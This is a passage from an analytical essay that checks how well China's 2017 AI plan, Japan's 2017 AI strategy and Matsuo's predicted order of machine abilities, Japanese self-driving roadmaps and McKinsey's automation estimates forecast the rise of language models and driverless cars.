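The plan mentions some ingredients of a pretrained model. The State Council listed unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, as a difficult problem for researchers to solve. It also asked for computing systems that could support large-scale training, but as part of the work on combining people and machines. The plan's closest phrase to "pretrained model" is "data-driven common AI data models". If "common" translates the Chinese *tongyong*, it could equally mean "general-purpose", and the phrase could be a brief reference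 to general AI. The plan did not combine these ingredients into a proposal for one general model, and the State Council expected separate systems for courts, farms, hospitals, schools and warehouses.

In a passage close to a forecast, the State Council wrote that five lines of work had "become the focus of the development of AI": big-data learning, cross-media processing, human–machine collaboration, swarm intelligence and autonomous systems. Big-data learning was a good choice, and so was cross-media processing, since today's leading models handle text, images and sound together, but swarm intelligence was not. The list was so broad that it was bound to contain some successes, and it gave officials no reason to prioritize language.

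According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Chinese leaders at the time mostly thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. That made AI look like 5G, where state investment had helped Chinese firms catch up.

### The industry ministry's targets for 2020

In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's Three-Year Action Plan for 2018–2020 set product targets for the first step. The plan, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), is one of the most precise documents of the period. The table gives its main targets for AI products and chips.

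| Product | Target for 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese speech recognition | 96% accuracy on average across settings | Probably met |
| Speech at a distance, and understanding of requests | 92% accuracy at five metres; 90% accuracy in identifying what the user wants | Not scored: the companies' published figures do not cover these |
| Chinese–English translation | Over 85% accuracy in both directions | Not scorable |
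| Face recognition in complex moving scenes | Over 97% of faces detected; over 90% correctly identified | Not scorable |
| Medical imaging | Over 95% of common diseases detected; under 1% missed; under 5% false alarms | Not scorable |
| Chips for training neural networks | 128 trillion operations a second; over 1 trillion a second per watt | Speed met, efficiency narrowly missed |

The many other targets included camera-drone stabilisers accurate to 0.005 degrees, a market share of over 90% for smart televisions, and a 20% cut in the operating costs of digital workshops.

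The evidence on speech comes from a special issue that a trade paper produced for the ministry's annual work conference. A year before the deadline, China Electronics News' *人工智能* (2019) ("Artificial Intelligence") put speech recognition accuracy above 97% for Baidu, iFlytek and Sogou, three of the main Chinese speech platforms, but did not give the test conditions. The ministry's target was an average over many settings, and a system that recognizes 97% of clear speech spoken into a microphone might do worse in a noisy kitchen.

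Huawei launched a training chip, the Ascend 910, in August 2019, and gave its speed as 256 trillion operations a second at up to 310 watts. That is double the ministry's speed target, but at about 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, the chip fell short of the efficiency target.

The other targets were poor measures, regardless of how good the products were. Translation accuracy has no natural unit, since a sentence can be mostly right, or right but clumsy. Face recognition accuracy depends on the cameras, the crowd and the number of people in the database, and the ministry did not name a test. Singer and Sheehan report that by the early 2020s the Chinese companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for face recognition, which suggests that the products were good but does not establish their accuracy. The medical targets overlap, because a system that detects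 95% of cases misses 5%, so the 1% limit on missed cases makes the 95% target redundant, unless the ministry was using "detect" in some other sense.

The ministry's technical assumptions are more revealing than its percentage targets. It set a separate accuracy target for each product because each was a separate system, whereas a single chatbot now translates, answers questions and works out what the user wants. Its examples of the networks that low-power chips for devices should run were convolutional networks, used mainly for images, and two kinds of recurrent network. The transformer, published six months earlier, soon replaced recurrent networks for language.

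The ministry also wanted a large public collection of annotated training data. JASON had likewise recommended that the Pentagon invest in labeled data. China was still pursuing this approach in December 2026, when a data official described a national annotation network covering seven pilot cities and 32 others, according to *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

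### How large the industry became

Whether China met the 150 billion yuan target for 2020 depends on whose figures are used. In September 2020 Wang Zhijun, a vice minister of industry, put the core industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). It would have had to triple in a year to meet the target. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry's own research institute, put the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1%, as Xinhua (2021) reported. That growth rate implies about 263 billion for 2019, five times Wang's figure, so the ministry and its institute must have counted different things.

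The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur made a commercial estimate close to Wang's. They expected the Chinese AI market to reach $6.27 billion, or about 43 billion yuan, in 2020, according to Xinhua's *China to become major impetus to global AI market growth* (2020). China missed the target by a wide margin on the narrow counts and doubled it on the broad one, so the target cannot be scored.

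In June 2022 the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, said that the core industry had passed 400 billion yuan, as reported in Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). Taken at face value, this met the 2025 target about three years early. It would also mean that the industry had grown eightfold in two and a half years, while the ministry's count of AI firms rose only from just over 2,600 to just over 3,000. A wider definition of the core industry is a much more likely explanation. In January 2021 the consultancy iResearch projected only a little over 450 billion yuan for 2025.

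Later figures have the same problem:

- For 2024, the body that compiles China's internet statistics put the AI industry above 700 billion yuan, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025). CAICT put it above 900 billion, in Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025).
- For 2025, the industry minister gave more than 1.2 trillion yuan, in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Another institute under the same ministry put the "core" sector at 4.77 trillion, as Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, reported.

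Chinese AI has grown a great deal since 2017, and every recent official figure meets the 2025 target. But the margin is weak evidence of success, because the ministry can choose what to count, which makes the target hard to miss.

CAICT's breakdown for 2024 shows what the broad definition includes. Applications brought in 566.5 billion yuan, with AI phones, computers and connected cars driving the growth, and infrastructure brought in 309.9 billion. Models and the software frameworks for building them, the part of the industry that made Chinese AI famous, brought in 31.5 billion, or about 3.5% of the total, according to TechNode (2025). The revenue figures therefore reveal very little about whether China could build a good language model.

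Under the ministry's current definition, China has already passed the State Council's 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan for the core industry. It is impossible to say whether it has done so under the 2017 definition. The other 2030 targets, including 10 trillion yuan for related industries, are not yet due. Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026) reports that the head of the state planning agency gave the same 10 trillion yuan figure as the expected total for 2030.

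### The models, the rules and the economy

The State Council also wanted China's technology to be level with the world's best by 2020. According to Singer and Sheehan, many in the Communist Party believed around that date that China had achieved this. China had become the largest producer of AI research papers, and its firms led in computer vision. Officials felt secure enough to tighten control of technology companies. After ChatGPT's release, they saw that Chinese firms had fallen behind. China met the 2020 goal for the narrow AI that the planners had in mind, but not for language models, where OpenAI already had GPT-3.

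China's aim for 2025 was to lead the world in "some technologies and applications". DeepSeek, a small company linked to a Chinese hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and Singer and Sheehan judged it comparable to the most advanced American models. By 10 March 2026 Chinese developers had built seven of the 28 highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, according to Chen (2026) in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*. In late 2026 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, although they trail the strongest American models by some months. China's lead in open models is enough to meet the 2025 goal, which covered only some areas. To meet the 2030 goal of overall leadership, China would have to close the remaining gap.

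The plan's legal goal for 2025 was an initial set of AI laws and regulations and a way to assess security. China met this goal more clearly than any other. The internet regulator issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on deepfakes and generative AI in 2023. Providers must register their generative AI services, and they registered 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024. China postponed a single comprehensive AI law, but the State Council had asked only for an initial system.

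The claim that AI would be the "main driving force" of economic transformation by 2025 has much less support. GDP passed 140 trillion yuan in the period to 2025, according to the translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform. The core AI industry's 1.2 trillion yuan would be less than 1% of that even if all of it were value added. AI could still be transforming other industries, but only a little over 30% of large manufacturers were using it by the end of 2025. The claim is too vague to score, but the evidence leans against it.

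### Did the plan cause the success?

One reading is that the plan worked because it supplied things that any kind of AI needs, such as engineers and capital. The State Council told universities to set up AI departments and admit more postgraduates. Provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and used subsidies to compete for companies. Singer and Sheehan describe how the plan steered existing government venture funds towards AI, including in inland regions where private investors were scarce. On this view, the planners' choice of the wrong technologies hardly matters, because engineers and capital can move to the right ones.

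The plan probably reinforced an investment boom more than it started one. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, but the plan came out more than halfway through 2017. Governments had also been creating venture funds since 2005, at an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018.

The opposite reading is that firms succeeded outside the plan. The plan's chosen technologies did not include large language models, and state research money went to the technologies it had chosen. In 2020, the year of GPT-3, the plan's flagship research programme published a call for proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*. The first topic was new neural networks modelled on the structure and function of the brain. The stated reasons were that existing networks relied on large numbers of labelled examples, were not robust and were not interpretable,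 the same reasons DARPA had given for AI Next. Research teams had to reduce the need for labelled data by an order of magnitude, which OpenAI had just done by a different method.

Even the plan's apparent successes are hard to credit to it. Face and speech recognition flourished after 2017, but the State Council had written that China already led the world in both.

In 2017 Triolo and Webster, two of Creemers's co-authors, thought government scientists and planners were unlikely to lead, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They wrote that Chinese firms would be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, "though it may not be a government plan that makes the ...". They forecast well who would build the technology. The State Council partly agreed, since it had told officials to let companies choose their technical routes, whereas some governments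 elsewhere expected public laboratories to do the hardest work. It also endorsed open-source development, which became the Chinese firms' main strategy.

The second reading is stronger about technology, but the first may be right about talent. DeepSeek did not need the State Council to direct it to language models, but it did need engineers, and the plan tried to increase their supply. Measuring that effect would require knowing how many of those engineers would have studied AI anyway, during a worldwide boom in the subject.

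Policy since ChatGPT has influenced firms more visibly. Charles Sun of Yale, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), describes subsidies that have reportedly halved the cost of electricity for some data centres using Chinese chips, and a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Zhipu, a Chinese model developer, adapted its models to Huawei's chips because public contracts more or less required it. Giving its models away suited DeepSeek, which was short of computing power, and also suited the state. Sun asks whether the bets built into the subsidies are technically sound, and the 2017 plan's bets on language were not.

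### From output to adoption

The State Council set a different kind of target in August 2025 with *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus. The plan contains no figure for the size of the industry and aims instead to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government and international cooperation. "New generation" smart devices and agents are to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

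The Three-Year Action Plan had one adoption target, the 90% share for smart televisions. AI Plus makes adoption its main target. It is also much less prescriptive about technology than the 2017 plan, supporting several technical paths, new model architectures and cheaper training. Under AI Plus, universities may count students' open-source work towards their degrees.

Adoption is a better measure than output if the aim is for people to use AI, but the new targets could prove as hard to score as the old ones. The State Council did not define the penetration rate, so it could be a share of people, firms or devices sold. It also put phones and agents in one category, although buying a new phone is very different from handing work to an agent. Shipments of AI phones, computers and similar devices passed 100 million in the first half of 2026, so ordinary replacement of old phones might take the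 figure most of the way to 70%. Neither target is due yet, but the first cannot be scored in 2027 unless the government publishes a definition.

The national legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, in March 2026. It promises "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for leadership in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in it, against six in the plan of 2021. Experts in the DigiChina forum drew attention to several other changes:

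- The government wants to get more out of scarce chips by pooling computing power in a national network, and to stop local officials from building data centres that nobody needs.
- Leading companies get more freedom to choose technical routes when they work on state-funded projects. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy at Georgetown, takes this as a sign that the state still struggles to turn university research into products.
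- The plan includes general-purpose AI, but only as something to explore. The annual work report for 2026 left it out. Johanna Costigan, one of the forum's editors, concludes that officials see it as a longer-term goal.

Chen wrote in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the tone on AI was "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many strong models. Chorzempa saw AI as central to the government's ambitions. Both descriptions fit a government that wants AI used throughout the economy but is in less of a hurry to build the most powerful system.

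China has kept some of its 2017 priorities. In December 2026 Wei Wei, the industry ministry's head of science and technology, named two frontier technologies that China should prepare for: world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and brain-inspired intelligence, which was on the State Council's list in 2017.

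## Japan's phased strategy: language expected late, driverless cars expected early

Japan had a national AI plan almost four months before China did. In April 2016 the prime minister ordered that a council be set up, and it finished the *人工知能技術戦略* (2017) ("Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy") on 31 March 2017. The council's members ran universities, national research institutes and committees of the main business federation. The strategy described three phases in which AI would spread through the economy but, unlike China's plan, set no monetary targets.

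The plan contains little about which abilities machines would gain first. Yutaka Matsuo, a deep learning researcher at the University of Tokyo who sat on several government panels, expected machines to learn to see, then to move, and only then to understand language. On this view, self-driving cars would come before good translation and office assistants.

### Three phases and four priorities

The council based its phases on how widely people would use AI:

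- **Phase 1, until about 2020.** Companies use data-driven AI within their own fields.
- **Phase 2, until some point between 2025 and 2030.** The use of AI and data becomes general and crosses the boundaries between fields.
- **Phase 3, after that.** The fields connect with each other and form an "ecosystem".

These dates covered only what would be technically possible. The council warned that new rules and public acceptance could take longer, but also that technology in fields such as self-driving was quite likely to advance sooner than expected.

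The council chose three priority areas: productivity; health, medical care and welfare; and mobility. It based the choice on their social urgency, their economic effects and how much AI could contribute. Information security was a fourth area that cut across the others. The charts for each area feature many robots, including factory robots that would reproduce the skills of master craftsmen and general-purpose robots that would eventually help with care at home "as a member of the family". For mobility, the council aimed to eliminate accidents caused by human error by 2030. An attached chart sets the weaker goal of reducing such accidents and eliminating deaths from them. Neither goal is due yet.

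The phases themselves can't be scored, because fair readers could disagree about whether the general use described in Phase 2 has happened. ChatGPT appeared during that phase and people in every field used it, which might count as general use. But the council was describing industries that share data and services, and it thought of AI as specialised technology that carries out particular tasks and complements human abilities.

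The council's main bet was that useful data would come from the sensors spreading to factories, hospitals and roads. It thought American internet companies had led so far because they controlled search engines and similar platforms, while Japan already had good manufacturing data. The council noticed that American companies were speeding up the use of language processing but treated this as one application among many.

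Two details about data look more important now than they probably did in 2017. The council wrote that a trained model is more valuable than the data behind it, and that Japan needed a way to circulate such models. Chinese companies later circulated theirs with great success by giving them away. The council also reported that copyright law prevented its three main research centres from sharing data from the Web. Its workaround was to temporarily assign researchers to whichever centre held the data. Web text became the training data for later language models, and Japan's parliament relaxed the law in 2018.

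### Matsuo's order of abilities

Matsuo drew his chart in September 2014 and published it in a popular book the next year. A version in his 2016 slides for foreign journalists, *人工知能は人間を超えるか* ("Will AI Surpass Humans?"), has six stages on a timeline to 2030.

| Stage | What the machine learns to do | Uses on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Images | Recognise what is in a picture | Diagnosis from scans, advertising |
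| 2. Several senses | Combine video, sound and other sensor data, and predict behaviour | Security, marketing |
| 3. Robotics | Connect its own actions with what it observes, and plan | Self-driving, logistics, construction, farming |
| 4. Interaction | Learn about the world by trial and error | Care, cooking, cleaning |
| 5. Symbol grounding | Attach words to the concepts it has already learned | Translation, selling abroad online |
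| 6. Knowledge acquisition | Learn from large amounts of language | Education, secretarial and office work |

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reproduced the same six stages, citing Matsuo's book, in the chapter *人工知能（AI）の現状と未来* (2016) ("The Present and Future of AI") of its annual white paper. It offered them as one example of what experts expected and noted that AI could develop in other ways. Its table gives only the years 2014, 2015 and 2020, so the timing of the last stages is much vaguer than in Matsuo's chart.

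The communications ministry wrote that deep learning alone could not produce an all-purpose AI, so research would increasingly aim at separate systems for specific problems, each using suitable data from its own field. This prediction was wrong for the same reason as the White House's similar claim.

The ministry also asked 27 experts where they would like to see AI used. Highly automated buses and taxis were among the top choices, with 22 votes, while better conversation between people and computers got 13. These were preferences, not forecasts, but they suggest that conversational AI was a lower priority in Japanese policy than automated transport.

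### Why language was supposed to come late

Matsuo's argument starts from the symbol grounding problem, the question of how words get their meaning. A person who knows what horses and stripes look like can work out what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". A computer that stores the words "zebra", "horse" and "stripes" can link them to each other, but not to anything in the world.

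He gave the fullest version in a lecture of November 2016, *加速する人工知能の進化と産業・社会への影響* ("The Accelerating Evolution of AI and Its Effects on Industry and Society"). It has four steps:

1. Older AI failed because people had to decide which features of the world mattered, such as whether an animal's ears are pointed. A husky has pointed ears, so a rule that separates dogs from wolves this way breaks down. Every such rule has exceptions.
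2. Deep learning finds the features itself. A network that looks at enough pictures forms something like the concept of a cat without anyone defining it.
3. A machine that can recognise its situation can also learn movements by trial and error, because it knows which situation each success or failure belongs to.
4. Once it has concepts from seeing and acting, it can attach words to them, and the words will then mean something.

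Matsuo compared this sequence to a baby's development. He also relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that a toddler's skills are harder for computers than an expert's. In the 1970s, computers could give medical diagnoses but could not stack blocks. Matsuo thought that if deep learning had given computers a toddler's skills, the rest should follow in the order that children learn them.

Matsuo proposed a testable definition of understanding, in which a machine understands a sentence if it can turn the sentence into a picture or video, and turn a picture or video into a sentence. Early systems could do a little of both. One captioned a photograph of a man in a black shirt playing a guitar, and another drew a crude picture for "A stop sign flying in blue skies". Matsuo reasoned that a computer could translate English to Japanese by drawing the English sentence and then describing the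 drawing in Japanese. He admitted he did not know how to handle abstract ideas this way. In his view, Google Translate understood nothing, because it only calculated which Japanese sentence most likely corresponded to an English one.

In the lecture he expected true machine translation in 10 to 15 years, between 2026 and 2031. By May 2017, in a talk that the ITU Association of Japan printed as *人工知能は人間を超えるか* (2017), he had cut this to three to five years for translation as good as a human interpreter's. He thought the order in his 2014 chart was almost entirely right and only the speed was wrong, since researchers were already getting close to language understanding.

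Matsuo's talk also included evidence against his route. Google had changed its translation method in the autumn of 2016, and he noted that the new version was much more accurate although it did not use images. He credited Google's data, computers and latest deep learning techniques, but still thought the translator needed at least a little input from images or robotics before it would be nearly complete.

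### The argument against text-trained models

GPT-3 learned from text alone, and ChatGPT brought the same approach to the public in 2022. Matsuo's chart, which ran to 2030, put office support in the last stage, several years too late. His revised date for translation was much more accurate, at least for written text.

The predicted order was also wrong. Image recognition came first, as predicted, but translation, teaching and office work, from Stages 5 and 6, reached hundreds of millions of people before machines could reliably cook, clean or care for anyone. Matsuo Lab's *AIの進化と日本の戦略* (2023) ("The Evolution of AI and Japan's Strategy") called language models a war of scale, in which Google's PaLM had reached 540 billion parameters, and noted that such models could explain why a joke is funny.

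In some cases, the dependence between the stages ran in reverse. Matsuo expected experience in the physical world to make language possible, but Google's engineers used language to help a robot deal with the physical world. Their model, PaLM-E, is a version of the language model PaLM that also takes in images and data from a robot's sensors. Tadahiro Taniguchi, a roboticist at Kyoto University, included it among his examples of general-purpose robot models based on large language models in *深層学習と記号システムのその先へ* ("Beyond Deep Learning and Symbol Systems"), a June 2024 briefing to an education ministry panel.

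The strongest defence of grounding separates what a machine can do with words from whether it understands them. Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, uses two versions of Alan Turing's test to make this distinction. A machine passes the verbal version if nobody can tell its use of language from a person's. To pass the robotic version, it must also sense and act as well as a person. Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* places language models in the verbal category and argues that grounding requires the ability to act as well as to sense. *Language Writ Large*, his conversation with ChatGPT, holds that such models do not understand, but accepts that how they do so well without understanding still needs explaining.

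Other researchers think that the models have exposed a mistake about language itself.

- Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, argues that language can generate coherent continuations of itself without any connection to the outside world, and that this was always true of it.
- The linguist Koji Kawahara, in *言語学からみた記号接地，問題？* ("Symbol Grounding from the Standpoint of Linguistics: A Problem?", 2025), argues that grounding is not a problem for language models and is not very important for how children acquire language.
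- Taniguchi, in *大規模言語モデルが学ぶ「言語」を生む* ("Producing the 'Language' That Large Language Models Learn", 2023), takes a middle position. Text has no meaning in itself, and whoever interprets it supplies the meaning, much as a mother interprets a baby's cry as hunger.

Another, simpler explanation for why Matsuo's route was unnecessary is that the people who wrote the training text could see, and they described what they saw. A model trained on millions of sentences about horses learns that they have four legs and run from danger because the writers knew it, so its grounding comes from them. If this is right, the zebra argument holds for a dictionary, where each word leads only to other words in a small closed list, but is much weaker for much of what people have written.

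Harnad's position may still be right, but Matsuo's forecast was wrong. Matsuo claimed that without grounding, machines would lack real understanding and would also be unable to translate well or do office work. They can now do both. The remaining question is about the nature of understanding, and no date or product can settle it.

Japanese research policy took some time to respond. In June 2021, a year after GPT-3, the government funding agency NEDO (New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization) published *人工知能（AI）技術分野における大局的な研究開発のアクションプラン*, an action plan for AI research. The plan described the huge sums that Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple were putting into language and image processing. But the first of its 12 research items was still AI that understands meaning, which NEDO hoped to achieve by combining symbolic reasoning with deep learning, the same hybrid that DARPA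 was pursuing.

### The robot that tried to get into the University of Tokyo

Japan also ran a public test of how well machines could handle language. In 2011 the National Institute of Informatics, a government research institute, started the Todai Robot Project under the mathematician Noriko Arai. Todai is short for the University of Tokyo, the country's most selective university. The team aimed for a high score on the national university entrance test by 2016 and a pass in Todai's own, much harder exam by 2021.

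The team entered its software in mock versions of the national test each year. Japanese schools report results as a deviation score, in which 50 is average and each 10 points is one standard deviation.

| Year | Marks | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 387 out of 900 | 45.1 |
| 2014 | 386 out of 900 | 47.3 |
| 2015 | 511 out of 950 | 57.8 |
| 2016 | 525 out of 950 | 57.1 |

An average score of 57 was good enough for many Japanese universities but far below what Todai requires. The robot's results also varied by subject. On a mock version of Todai's mathematics paper for science applicants, its deviation score was 76.2, because the team could convert many questions into equations and solve them with a computer algebra program. In written English it got 95 out of 200, roughly the average. It often failed when it had to follow a conversation or work out what a passage implied.

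In November 2016 the institute announced that it was giving up on the Todai exam. The software matched patterns in questions without understanding them, so the team did not expect the methods of the time to bring much more improvement. The robot was beating most of the students it competed with, and Arai suspected that many of them could not read well either. She went on to test the reading skills of Japanese teenagers.

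Google's researchers published the transformer seven months after the announcement. In 2019 a system from NTT, the telecoms company that had worked on the robot's English, scored 185 out of 200 on the national test's written English paper, a deviation score of 64.1. The system used the new pretrained language models.

LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, then gave general chatbots the national test each year. In January 2024 GPT-4 got about two-thirds of the marks, a little more than the average student. A year later OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got about 90%. In 2025 LifePrompt also gave o1 and DeepSeek's R1 the Todai exam, and cram school teachers marked the answers. Both models scored above the pass mark for the most competitive stream, which leads to medicine.

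The project missed its goal, and machines passed Todai's exam about four years after the project's deadline. Its leaders were right that their methods had reached their limits. But they thought a machine would need to understand meaning in some deeper way, and did not foresee that more text and larger networks would get one through the exam. Neither o1 nor R1 had a body or anything like a childhood.

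On the exam, Arai's Todai Robot was best at mathematics and weak at English, whereas GPT-3 was fluent in English and poor at arithmetic. A forecast based on the robot's strengths would have got the order of progress over the next four years backwards.

### What Japan expected of self-driving cars

Matsuo placed self-driving in Stage 3, two stages before translation. He reasoned that driving, like picking up objects, takes no advanced language ability. Dogs and cats can move around safely, and the obstacle for machines had been recognition. By the end of 2015, neural networks had an error rate of 3.6% in the ImageNet contest, against 5.1% for a person. Matsuo showed audiences a model car from the Japanese company Preferred Networks that had learned by trial and error to cross junctions without traffic lights, even when a person steered another car recklessly around it.

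Engineers describe self-driving using six levels from SAE International, an association of automotive engineers:

- **Level 0.** The driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings.
- **Level 1.** The car controls either steering or speed.
- **Level 2.** The car controls both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time.
- **Level 3.** The car drives itself in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may look away but must take over when the car asks.
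- **Level 4.** The car drives itself within set limits, such as one district or good weather, and never needs a person to take over there.
- **Level 5.** The car can drive anywhere that a person could.

The big step is from Level 2 to Level 3, where responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the machine. A taxi company can do without a driver only at Level 4 or above.

The 2017 strategy's mobility chart moves from Levels 1 and 2 to Level 3 and then Level 4. The government put firmer dates in a separate series, the *Public–Private ITS Initiative/Roadmaps*, which it revised every year with the car industry. The 2017 edition gave three main targets.

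| Target | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 private cars on motorways | 2020 | Honda leased out 100 Legend saloons from March 2021. Their system worked only in slow traffic |
| Driverless transport services in limited areas (Level 4) | 2020 | The first licensed service began in May 2023, in the town of Eiheiji |
| Level 4 private cars on motorways | 2025 | Missed. No carmaker was selling one in Japan at the end of 2025 |

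Honda came within a few months of the date, but its system was so limited that it was hardly the car the planners had in mind. Eiheiji's service used a small cart that ran along a two-kilometre path at up to 12 kilometres an hour. The service stopped for several months after the cart touched an unattended bicycle.

The United States and China have gone much further than Japan with driverless cars. In early 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, reported more than 400,000 paid driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service had reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, mostly in Chinese cities. Japan had short shuttle routes and some trials. Waymo had begun mapping Tokyo in 2025 with human drivers.

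Driverless taxis operate commercially, but only in selected cities, whereas anyone with an internet connection can use a language model. Japan's dates for Level 4 were too early. The council's warning that self-driving might beat expectations was wrong, at least in Japan, and JASON's more pessimistic chapter was closer to the truth.

### Why driving took longer than conversation

The ImageNet results that made Matsuo optimistic help explain why driverless cars took longer than the strategy expected. Average accuracy improved quickly, and an error rate of 3.6% was low enough to win the contest, but a car that misread 3.6% of the things in front of it would soon crash. Drivers also have to cope with rare events, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer directing traffic against the lights. Each kind of rare event hardly ever appears in the training data, but there are so many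 kinds that together they are common. Launchbury had made the same criticism of second-wave AI.

A chatbot has this fault too, but its mistakes usually do little harm, because a user who gets a clumsy translation can ask again. A driverless car has about a second to respond correctly, and nobody can undo a crash. This is why OpenAI could release ChatGPT with known errors and improve it in public, while a taxi company could not do the same with driverless cars.

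Proving that a car is safe is also slow, for a reason that has nothing to do with AI. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the arithmetic in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a driverless car has the same death rate, p per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in m miles is about e^(−pm). To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as people, that chance must fall to 0.05, which gives

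m = ln(20) / p ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and would have to start again after any major software change. A single death along the way would lengthen the test. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a driver. Because injuries are much more common than deaths, Waymo could already compare its injury record with that of human drivers, but it could not yet compare its death rate with the same confidence.

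Cost is also an obstacle for driverless cars. A company can copy a language model to a new country almost for free, but a driverless taxi service needs vehicles with expensive sensors, depots, remote staff who help stuck cars, and usually a detailed map of each new city.

Driverless cars also depended on changes in the law. Japan had to amend its road traffic and vehicle laws twice, making Level 3 legal in April 2020 and Level 4 in April 2023. Regulators can also end a service quickly. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The 2017 council had warned that rules and public acceptance would take time, but it did not estimate how long.

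Law and cost don't fully explain the delay, because robots have also been slow to arrive in kitchens and on farms, where there is less to regulate. The other obstacle is data. Text was already on the Web, but there was no comparable record of movement, so in 2016 Google ran 14 robot arms side by side to learn how to grasp objects. In 2017 Matsuo estimated that a company would need 50,000 labelled photographs to sort tomatoes acceptably into ten grades, and 10 million to match an experienced farmer, at a cost of 100 million to 1 billion yen (roughly $1 million to $9 million). He thought this a reasonable price for a factory, though the resulting machine would recognise only tomatoes.

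### Japan's bet on machines that move

Matsuo's advice to Japanese industry followed from the order in which he expected AI to gain abilities. He divided the market into an information route, which included email, scheduling and answering questions, and a movement route of machines that handle physical things. American companies and the English language dominated the information route, and he saw no way in for Japanese firms. No company had yet won on the movement route, and Japan made good robots, cars and machine tools. He compared the two routes to qualifying groups whose winners would meet in a final.

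He was right about who would win the information route, and right that the movement route would still be open years later. But his scheme wrongly assumed that the groups would stay separate until the final. The companies that won with language now have a component that robot makers want, as PaLM-E suggested. A Japanese firm that followed his advice, built a better arm and left language to the Americans may have to license from them the software its robot needs to understand instructions.

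In May 2017 he expected cooking machines to spread through the restaurant industry in 10 to 20 years, starting with beef bowls because they are simple and sell in large numbers. That forecast is not due until 2027 at the earliest.

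## Consultancy forecasts: McKinsey, PwC and Gartner

Ministries and defence agencies mostly wanted to know what machines would be able to do, while the clients of consulting firms wanted to know which jobs machines would affect and when. In 2017 and 2018, McKinsey and PwC answered with percentages and dates. Gartner, a technology research firm, published a yearly chart forecasting how long each new technology would take to be widely adopted.

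McKinsey and PwC mostly estimated technical potential, the share of work that machines could do if employers used them wherever they were good enough. Adoption, the share that machines actually do, is smaller and comes later. Both firms explained the difference, but readers often mistook the estimates for forecasts of job losses.

### How McKinsey put a date on each ability

The McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, published *A Future That Works* in January 2017. Four years earlier Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated how likely computers were to take over each whole occupation. McKinsey's researchers thought this too coarse, because hardly anyone's job consists of one task. They worked in four steps:

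1. They divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities. A shop assistant, for instance, greets customers, answers questions about products, takes payments and tidies up.
2. They drew up a list of 18 capabilities, from fine motor skills to creativity, and recorded which ones each activity needs. They also recorded how good a worker has to be at each: below the human median, at the median or in the top quarter.
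3. They estimated when technology would reach each of those levels in each capability.
4. They counted an activity as automatable once machines had every capability it needed, and added up the hours.

If t(c) is the year when machines reach the required level in capability c, an activity a becomes automatable in the year

T(a) = the latest t(c) among the capabilities that a needs.

T(a) is the date when the last of the capabilities needed for activity a becomes available. The technical potential in year y is the share of working hours spent on activities with T(a) no later than y.

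McKinsey concluded that people spent about half their working time on activities that the technology of 2017 could do. It estimated that fewer than 5% of occupations could be automated completely, but that machines could do at least 30% of the work in about 60% of occupations.

After ChatGPT's release, McKinsey revised many of its estimates of when AI would reach particular capabilities. Its chart collection *What's the future of generative AI?* compares the old and new estimates. All the dates are approximate.

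| Capability | Human-level performance, as estimated in 2017 | As estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding natural language | 2055 | 2025 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 |
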